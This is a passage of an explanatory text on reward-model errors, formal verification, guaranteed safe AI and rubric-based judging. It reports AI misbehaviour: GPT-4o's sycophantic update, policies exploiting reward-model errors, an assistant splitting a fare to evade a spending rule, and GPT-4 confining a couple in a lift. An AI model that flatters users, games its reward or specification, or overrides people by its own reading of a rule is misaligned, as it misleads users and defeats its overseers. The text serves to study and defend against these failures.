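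Some errors are so large that even a strict KL limit doesn't help. Suppose one itinerary in a million contains a string of text that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points. A policy that produces such itineraries one time in a thousand gains 10 points on average, at a KL of only 0.006 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies can reach arbitrarily high scores at almost no KL while being no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving true quality.

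Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They deliberately searched for high-scoring nonsense, and the text they found would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13 nats. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, so they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, though a cap does nothing about smaller errors.

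An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks. These models differed only in their random seeds and had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and chat.

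Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single ones, especially when the five were pretrained separately. But some faults remained because all five models shared them. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, policies trained to write good summaries made them too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain how shared errors limit an ensemble. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

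$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, averaging five judges' scores reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. In one test, four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Developers can't detect an error that all the judges share from the scores alone. If every judge overrates flattery by a point, their scores are the same as accurate judges would give if flattery were worth a point. Developers need evidence from outside the ensemble to tell the difference, such as a correct answer or a person's considered opinion. In a small test on maths problems, Afrin and Shihab found that five judges picked slightly better answers than single judges did, but no weighting scheme clearly beat a plain average.

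Pessimism means lowering a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the adjusted score

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over the plausible rewards for that response. Suppose three reward models score a trip with a tight connection 3, 3 and 0, and all score a direct train 1.9. The plain average favours the tight connection, by 2 to 1.9. With $\beta$ at 1, the adjusted scores are 1.0 and 1.9, so the train wins. A very large $\beta$ brings back the plain average, and a very small one leaves only the lowest score. Pessimism helps when the reward models disagree, but if all three overrate the tight connection equally, the formula changes nothing.

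Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses addresses the problem of unfamiliar responses more directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, with a retrained reward model for each, would add $b\,d \ln k$ to the true reward if $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. They didn't test this. Retraining on new comparisons also wouldn't correct errors that annotators keep making.

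### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Three days later, OpenAI began to reverse the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on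 short-term feedback.

Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

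The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting the problem because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as did the new reward signal. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model does well in both training and testing. The expert testers provided evidence that did not come from these ratings.

OpenAI hasn't published an experiment showing what would have happened without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy the signal caused. The company added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. A comparable safeguard for a travel assistant would be to ask travellers about the trip once they are home and to keep their answers out of the training data.

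## Formal specifications and what a proof establishes

Tests like those OpenAI ran on its GPT-4o update can only sample what a system does, while a proof can cover every run possible under a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. To get a proof, developers have to replace an instruction such as "don't overspend" with a formula that a computer can check, and the formula may not mean what they intended.

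### The spending rule in temporal logic

A formula in temporal logic combines atomic predicates with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time (*SCP-NL2TL*, 2026). An atomic predicate is a basic fact that is true or false at each step. The travel assistant's rule needs two: *large*, meaning that the assistant makes a payment above €250 at this step, and *confirm*, meaning that the user gives a confirmation at this step. The table lists the usual operators with their definitions from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022).

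| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G x | x always holds |
| F x | x holds at least once, now or later |
| X x | x holds at the next step |
| x U y | y eventually holds, and x holds until then |

"No payment above the limit until the user confirms" seems to translate directly into

$$\neg\,\text{large} \;\; \mathbf{U} \;\; \text{confirm},$$

where ¬ means "not". But U requires the confirmation to happen eventually. A user who only ever books cheap coaches, and so never confirms anything, would put the assistant in breach of the rule. About half of the students in one round of the study by Greenman and colleagues missed this feature of "until". The usual remedy is the weak until, W, which also allows *confirm* never to happen as long as *large* never does.

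The worse fault of the formula with W is that it restricts nothing after the user confirms one purchase. If the user confirms a €300 flight in March, the assistant can spend €2,000 on a hotel in April and €5,000 on a cruise in May without asking.

### How a checker searches for violations

Model checking verifies a system by searching through everything it could do. Suppose the assistant's program stores one value, *approved*, which starts as "no". While it is "no", the assistant can search, make small payments and ask the user for confirmation. A confirmation changes it to "yes", after which the assistant can make payments of any size. The programmer forgot to change it back to "no", so it stays "yes" for all later payments.

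The checker keeps track of the program's stored value and of whether the rule is still waiting for a confirmation. Only two combinations can arise:

- *Approved* is "no" and the rule is waiting. Searching and small payments change nothing, and a confirmation leads to the other combination. The assistant can't make a large payment.
- *Approved* is "yes" and the rule has no further requirements. Whatever the assistant does, it stays here.

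The checker has examined every possible step from every combination the assistant can reach, and none breaks the rule. It therefore confirms that the rule holds for runs of any length. The proof is sound, but it does not rule out the user losing €7,000.

To repair the rule, we can make it start again after each large payment:

$$(\neg\,\text{large} \; \mathbf{W} \; \text{confirm}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big(\text{large} \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\neg\,\text{large} \; \mathbf{W} \; \text{confirm})\big).$$

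In words, the user must confirm before the first large payment and again between any two large payments. With the same program, the checker now reaches a third combination, in which *approved* is "yes" but the rule is waiting for confirmation. The program fails the check, with a counterexample in which the user confirms once and the assistant then makes two large payments. If the programmer resets *approved* after each large payment, the program passes.

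The repaired rule still lets the assistant take a confirmation for a €300 flight and spend €3,000 on something else, because *confirm* doesn't record what the user agreed to. To prevent this, the developers would have to change the atomic facts so that a confirmation specifies a booking and a price. The journey in two €200 legs would still satisfy the rule, since neither payment is large. The checker could find the programmer's mistake only once someone had corrected the rule.

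Real systems have far more combinations. Thirty yes-or-no values can produce over a billion, so checkers use compact representations and logic solvers to avoid listing them all. The checker also needs a description of how the user and the booking sites can behave. Engineers often include more behaviours than would really occur, as Seshia and colleagues explain, because a system that is safe against every behaviour in the description is then safe against the real ones. But a very loose description produces false alarms. If it allows booking sites to charge any amount at any time, the checker will report violations that no assistant could prevent.

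### Can people tell when a specification is wrong?

Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate English sentences into temporal logic. Researchers who had used the logic before got 28% of their answers wrong, and students who had taken classes in it got 47% wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always", so that a formula restricted one moment when it should have restricted all of them. The first version of the spending rule fails in much the same way. Both groups did better at translating formulas into English, where researchers got 15% wrong and students about 23%.

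People find it hard to work out a formula's consequences. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. The participants were right 45% of the time, although always answering yes would have scored about 50%, since half of the specifications were valid. They tended to accept specifications, including invalid ones. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. The participants had only a short introduction to the game and the notation, so engineers working on their own system might do better. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and none had tested this on people.

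Language models can now write the formulas, but *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that someone without training will struggle to tell whether a valid formula matches the original request. It suggests having the model explain which part of the request each part of the formula represents, and drawing the formula as a timeline. The capture-the-flag results are a reason to test such aids before relying on them.

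In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) proposes testing a specification with examples. It should accept correct results (Lahiri's "soundness") and reject incorrect ones ("completeness"). In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test found the gap by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

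The same test works on the spending rule. The user would accept a run in which they confirm, the assistant pays, they confirm again, and it pays again. They would reject the same run without the second confirmation. The version with a single "until" allows both, so it is incomplete. But the test requires someone to decide which runs are acceptable, and Lahiri says only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

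A system called TiCoder makes this easier by finding inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs and asking the user which is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. These questions resemble the comparisons used to train reward models, except that each answer rules out particular readings of the request.

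### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of verification to advanced AI. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

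The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs instead of its inner workings. For example, a language model could propose a booking, and a separate component could allow the payment only if it came with a valid proof. Shields, which block forbidden actions, work similarly. Developers also don't have to specify the components that are hard to specify, such as the part of a self-driving car that recognises people. Seshia and colleagues note that it is straightforward to require the whole car to keep a minimum distance from any object.

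Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples are for the travel assistant.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The assistant books whatever it likes |
| 1 | Human judges use their intuitions and preferences | Annotators rate itineraries |
| 2 | Rules in natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Don't buy anything the user would be upset to find on their card" |
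| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The spending rule |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying human concepts | Never book a connection that a trained network classes as stressful |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | Hundreds of clauses on visas, refunds and delays |
| 6 | Comprehensive formal rules written by hand | A full definition of harm to a traveller |
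| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context | No example exists |

RLHF is closest to level 1, since it starts from annotators' judgements, and written principles applied by a language model belong at level 2. Learned concepts enter at level 4. A proof at that level would show that the assistant never books a connection that the network classes as stressful. If the network has learned to class only short connections as stressful, the assistant can book a four-hour overnight wait in a closed station, and the proof will still be correct. The network needs the same validation as a reward model, especially if the assistant searches through many connections for one that passes.

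The scale doesn't measure how many situations a specification covers. For example, the spending rule ranks above the sentence about upsetting purchases, though the sentence covers far more of what could go wrong. Whether anyone could write a level 7 specification is a separate dispute about whether harm and human values can be fully specified.

The other two parts have similar scales. World models range from no model at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to causal models that experts have audited and to abstractions proved faithful to the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests, through automated searches for inputs that cause failures, to proofs short enough for a person to read.

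### When the world model is wrong

A proof about the travel assistant might assume that booking sites charge the price they display. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how such errors add up. If the world model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers $n$ steps, then the probability that the system obeys the specification in the real world is at least

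$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

With a 0.1% chance of error per step, this is 99.9% after one step and about 90% after 100. After 1,000 steps it is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

The proof therefore supports only about 37% confidence that the assistant will get through 1,000 steps without breaking the rule. The true probability may be higher, since many errors in the world model would do no harm. To guarantee 99% over the same period, the developers would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. They could instead verify the assistant for 100 steps at a time, but confidence over ten such periods would still be about 37% unless the developers check the world model against reality between periods and correct it.

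Making the world model less specific can make it more reliable. A model that predicts only that tomorrow's fare will be between €50 and €1,000 is much less likely to be wrong than one that predicts €180. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way, by listing a set of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The drawback, which Seshia and colleagues describe, is that the more the model allows, the fewer useful plans anyone can prove safe.

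### Compared with a learned reward model

| | Formal specification | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what its atomic facts can describe | Scores any response, but may be badly wrong on unfamiliar ones |
| Precision | A definite yes or no, given the facts | A number with an error of unknown size |
| Readability | People can inspect every clause, though they often misjudge the consequences | People can't read the rule in the network's weights and have to probe it with examples |
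| Revision | Edit a clause and run the proof again | Collect new comparisons, retrain and repeat the tests |
| What a proof can show | Every run in the world model obeys the rule | At most, that a policy does well by the learned scores |

An assistant can also satisfy a formal specification completely. Once it has asked for every confirmation the spending rule requires, it gains nothing by asking for more. With a reward model, it could usually score higher, and searching for higher scores tends to find the model's errors. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be fully satisfied. They add that reward functions typically can't express some properties that logic can, such as claims about what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

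But a specification is also a proxy for what people want, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that Goodhart's law applies to it. An assistant that is rewarded for fast trips and must obey the spending rule has a reason to split a €400 fare into two payments. A more capable assistant will find such gaps more reliably, so a specification that is good enough for a simple program may not be for a powerful AI.

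### The debate over formal verification

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal methods as one part of AI safety but thinks that several papers claim too much for them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to prove anything useful about it. It also argues that guaranteed safe AI leaves the safety problem in place and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

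The example in the talk is a 2023 proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that what they make is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Other critics point out that engineers have formally verified software for Mars landers and parts of self-driving cars, but that these proofs cover only code and simplified models. Nobody has proved that a lander will land safely or that a car won't crash. Proving that a chatbot's answer will mislead nobody would require a model of everyone who might read it. Even with a perfect model, predicting what will happen would require accurate measurements of the world's starting state. A laboratory that receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser also has to establish that the machine on its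 bench is the one the proof describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer several of these points. They propose to verify only what a large model produces, not its weights. Their DNA example, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, is narrower than the one Hatfield-Dodds attacks. Checking an order against a fixed list doesn't require a theory of the human body, though it also doesn't protect anyone from a pathogen missing from the list. They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans would be dangerous only in a world predictable enough to plan in, so accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit. They concede that modelling human behaviour may involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

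Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can check explicit assumptions and monitor them while the system runs. But it doesn't fully answer the objection that the problem has only moved. If the world model leaves out a baggage fee, a proof based on that model can't account for it, but a real-world trial can reveal it. Proofs and trials fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both.

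### What AI provers have changed

AI already helps with writing proofs for formal verification, although critics had also doubted that it would help with verification in time to matter. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes how AI systems complete correctness proofs for cryptographic code in real use. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, confirms the results.

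In another project, ten AI agents built and verified a file compression library on their own. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in April 2026, using another AI agent and more than 105 million test runs. The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, but they did find that a malformed file could crash the archive reader, which had no specification. They also found a serious memory fault in Lean's runtime, the software that the program runs on and that every proof assumes is correct.

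One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any file under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The library's other proofs deal with the compression format, but this theorem alone has the same kind of gap as the specification that an empty list could satisfy.

Specifications can also contain errors. Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding two bugs in the specification of an encryption method in libcrux, a verified library from the company Cryspen. The two companies are in a public dispute, and Cryspen had written that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. If the report is right, the code was verified against a faulty specification.

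### How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aims, set out in a thesis published in early 2024, were to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

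In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a planned strand of machine learning research because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and specialised ones no longer seemed worth developing. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

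By May 2026 the programme had a revised thesis and a new director, Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. The programme's first application is cybersecurity. An earlier US defence programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, but the proofs took a lot of work, which AI may now reduce. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams can get £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security products, which AI will help verify and a separate team will attack with AI tools.

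The change is a sensible response to what AI can now do, but it also moves the programme into a field where specifications are comparatively easy to write. A firewall rule can refer to addresses and data packets without defining harm or happiness. Success there would show that AI can make verification much less work, but it would be weaker evidence that anyone can specify what a household robot or a medical adviser should do.

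Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people express their goals and that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann also says it is difficult to show a buyer or regulator that a proof applies to the system in front of them.

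The programme also considers whose preferences the specifications should represent. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy, studying how specifications and verification can reflect society's values. Ammann wants methods for groups to deliberate over acceptable risks and for combining people's preferences when information about those preferences is incomplete.

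Writing specifications therefore raises the same problems as relying on annotators' answers. Suppose officials ask the public how reliable an AI-controlled power grid should be. People might accept having power 99.9% of the time but reject nearly nine hours of blackouts a year, even though the two are equivalent. Engineers could prove that the grid meets a limit based on either answer, but the proof wouldn't establish which answer to use.

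## Written principles applied by a learned judge

Developers can also write principles in ordinary language, such as "don't buy anything the user would be upset to find on their card", and have a language model judge whether responses follow them. This is level 2 on the scale of specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

### Constitutions, model specifications and rubrics

In this field, a constitution is a document of values and rules that an AI system should follow in every conversation. Anthropic publishes one for its model Claude. A model specification, or model spec, describes how a developer intends its models to behave (Chan, *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*). The two overlap so much that *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) counts Claude's constitution as a model spec. OpenAI's Model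 Spec also gives each section a level of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones.

A rubric is narrower than a constitution and lists criteria for judging responses, usually to one prompt or one kind of task. For example, "be open about costs" belongs in a constitution, while "the quoted price includes the luggage fee" belongs in a rubric for one trip. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares a constitution to a prior, which sets out what matters before any request arrives, and a rubric to what the prior becomes once the request is known.

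The oldest method of this kind is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer against a randomly chosen principle, the model rewrites the answer, and developers train a new model on the rewrites. In the second, the new model writes pairs of responses, and a judge model picks the response in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle. These choices replace human comparisons in reinforcement learning.

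Rubrics split a judge's verdict on a response into parts, because a single overall verdict doesn't show what the judge gave weight to. Some developers write a new rubric for every prompt, and some newer methods also revise the criteria as the policy changes. According to a survey by Shan and Shao, technical reports suggest that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all use rubric-like criteria, though the reports often give few details. Shan and Shao don't try to rank the rubric methods, because studies of them use such different models and tests.

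### From criteria to a training signal

Suppose a user writes, "Get me to Lisbon by Friday evening for under €200. I'll have a heavy suitcase." The developers, or a language model they use, turn this request into criteria that a judge can check with a yes or no. They then weight each criterion, for example 5 if it is critical, 3 if major and 1 if minor, as Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) do in *Rubricon*.

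The travel assistant writes two responses, a terse recommendation of a train and a detailed plan for a coach that arrives on Saturday. The judge checks each response against each criterion.

| Criterion | Weight | Train | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in Lisbon by Friday evening | 5 | Yes | No |
| Costs under €200, including luggage | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| States how many changes there are | 3 | No | Yes |
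| States whether the ticket is refundable | 1 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 10/14 = 0.71 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

The score is a weighted sum, divided by the total weight so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, s_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k(x, y)$ is 1 if the judge decides that response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets the criterion and 0 if not. Rubrics can also list faults, such as inventing a departure time. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a response earns a fault's weight by avoiding that fault.

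The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the group, here 0.68. It makes the train response more likely and the coach response less likely, then moves on to the next prompt.

In a weighted sum, success on one criterion can offset failure on another. Suppose the developers add two minor criteria, a friendly tone and clear headings, and only the coach response meets them. The coach response now scores 11/16, or 0.69, and the train response 10/16, or 0.63, so training pushes the assistant towards a trip that arrives a day late. Developers could avoid this by giving a score of zero to any response that fails a critical criterion, but they would have to know which criteria are critical.

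### Splitting Claude's constitution into criteria

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into a rubric of 329 items. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. One item, for example, measures how far a clever argument moves a response towards breaking an absolute rule, from 0 (holds firm) to 2 (treats the argument as potentially decisive).

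They revised the items until each covered one behaviour. They split an item on political balance into two, one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning ones, because a single score can't distinguish a response that develops both sides from one that develops neither. For sycophancy, the grader also gets a fresh response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the model's judgement changes. This is a better measurement than counting compliments, since some work deserves praise. They left out deliberate underperformance because nobody can detect it in one response without knowing what the model can do.

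The constitution contains no numerical weights, so the researchers estimated them. They gave the full text to three open language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) and had each one rank sets of responses by how well they followed the constitution. Each model also scored the responses on 89 items, mostly ones on which responses varied enough to be informative. The researchers then used the Plackett-Luce model to find the weights that best predicted each language model's rankings from its scores.

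The weights therefore represent how a fairly small language model applied the constitution, which can differ from its intended meaning. Gemma's fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The researchers could correct this error because they could see the positive weight on "sycophancy".

To test the effect of changing a weight, they used the new reward to pick the best of several existing responses to each prompt, then trained the model to imitate those picks.

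| Change to the weights | Main effect | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|
| More for conservative arguments, less for liberal ones | Answers became more conservative, even on topics left out of training | Harmfulness changed little |
| More for helpfulness | Answers did more of what users asked | Answers became more harmful, and some models became more liberal |
| A penalty for sycophancy | Ratings of a text depended less on whether the user liked it | Some dependence remained |

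Harmfulness rose partly because the test used requests where the more helpful of two responses was also the less safe one. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions changed little between settings, though some trained models did worse than the originals.

Gaebler and colleagues also corrupted some of the preference data by switching choices about job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations, while models trained with the rubric barely changed. The rubric records whether a response treats similar people differently but not whom it favours, so it cannot directly reward stereotypes. The same restriction would be harmful if the rubric left out something users cared about.

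These experiments trained models to imitate the best of a fixed set of responses and used no reinforcement learning, so the models could not search for new responses that exploit the rubric.

### Model-written and human-written rubrics

Good rubrics are expensive. Tkachenko and colleagues note that a single dataset can require hundreds of doctors or bankers, so developers often have a language model write the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this reduces judges' agreement with human preferences. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses that are likely to mislead a judge, for instance because the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. Experts wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. The table gives, for each of four of the judges, the percentage of pairs on which it agreed with the human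 preference.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All of these judges predate the strongest models of late 2026, and the pairs are deliberately hard, so the absolute scores are weak evidence about performance in ordinary use. The gap between the last two columns is more informative, because only the rubric changed. It was 22 to 28 points for all seven judges in this comparison. Generating more rubrics per prompt didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

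Across five ways of generating rubrics with a model, between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, though some of those may still have been reasonable. The model-written rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required a good response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric had criteria for the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred a response that made up a rate of 3%.

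Judges still made some errors with human rubrics. One noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.

Methods for generating rubrics are improving. Tkachenko and colleagues draft five rubrics and keep the one that best separates a stronger model's responses from a weaker model's. They then add missing criteria and remove bad ones. The resulting rubrics rank responses more like expert rubrics do, with 9% better agreement than the best alternative method. But the method also removes any criterion that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the stronger one. If stronger models flattered users more, this step could delete a criterion against flattery.

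A rubric can also look complete until someone tries it on real work. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One solution uses formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers. Both pass a rubric that checks only the totals, but the fixed numbers won't update when someone edits the sheet. Their method finds such gaps by comparing several attempts at a task. In their main test, which relied mostly on single attempts, the method's rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, while rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet alone passed 42.6%.

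### Do published specifications contradict themselves?

A rubric based on a constitution or model spec also inherits any contradictions in it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) looked for such contradictions using 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. It drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

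This produced over 410,000 scenarios, and the main analysis covers a varied subset of 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each one, and a judge model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each response favoured either value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Companies want different things from their models, so these disagreements don't prove that any specification is faulty. The results for five OpenAI models are better evidence, because OpenAI's Model Spec applies to all of them. Three judge models checked the five models' responses against it. By majority vote, all five responses failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When five quite different responses all fail, there may be no response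 that could pass. For example, if a request has both dangerous and legitimate uses, refusing it breaks the principle "assume best intentions", but answering it may break a safety rule.

But the five models may also have behaved badly. Xie and colleagues point out that behaviour is indirect evidence about a document, and that a contradiction can go unnoticed if every model resolves it the same way. They therefore examined the text of OpenAI's Model Spec itself, in the version released on 18 August 2026. They divided it into 405 rules and grouped related rules with the same level of authority, since the document already specifies how to resolve conflicts between levels. A language model then searched each group for contradictions. For each one, it had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the text resolves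 the conflict.

The search produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers accepted five. In one, a developer wants an automatic translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", with no comments. Under one rule the model should return only the translation, and under another it should point out the false premise. In another case, a law requires leaving something out and forbids mentioning the omission, while the Model Spec requires telling the user about it.

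At least one of the five conflicts is doubtful. In that case, one rule allows the assistant to be polite to avoid making certain anxieties worse, and another forbids flattering users. A response without flattery satisfies both, because the first rule doesn't require politeness. Still, OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began discussing the cases internally.

Developers also test whether their models follow the specification. Such tests are verification rather than validation, because they don't check whether the specification itself captures what people want. OpenAI reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, 2026) reports gaps of up to 20% between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, even when the developer's own model is the judge.

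### How the judge reads the words

Written criteria make validation easier because people can dispute them. If a traveller doesn't care about refunds, the developers can delete that line. If the judge wrongly decides the train arrives on time, they can find the mistake in one row of the table. With an ordinary reward model, they would see only a lower score than they expected.

However, agreeing on the wording of a principle doesn't settle how a judge will apply it. The three judges in the stress test had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged that a response providing one complied with the Model Spec because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established science broke the requirement to be factual. People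 could reasonably disagree about this case too.

He et al. describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. When told of a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 shut a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later interpreted "harm" in the same law differently and let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

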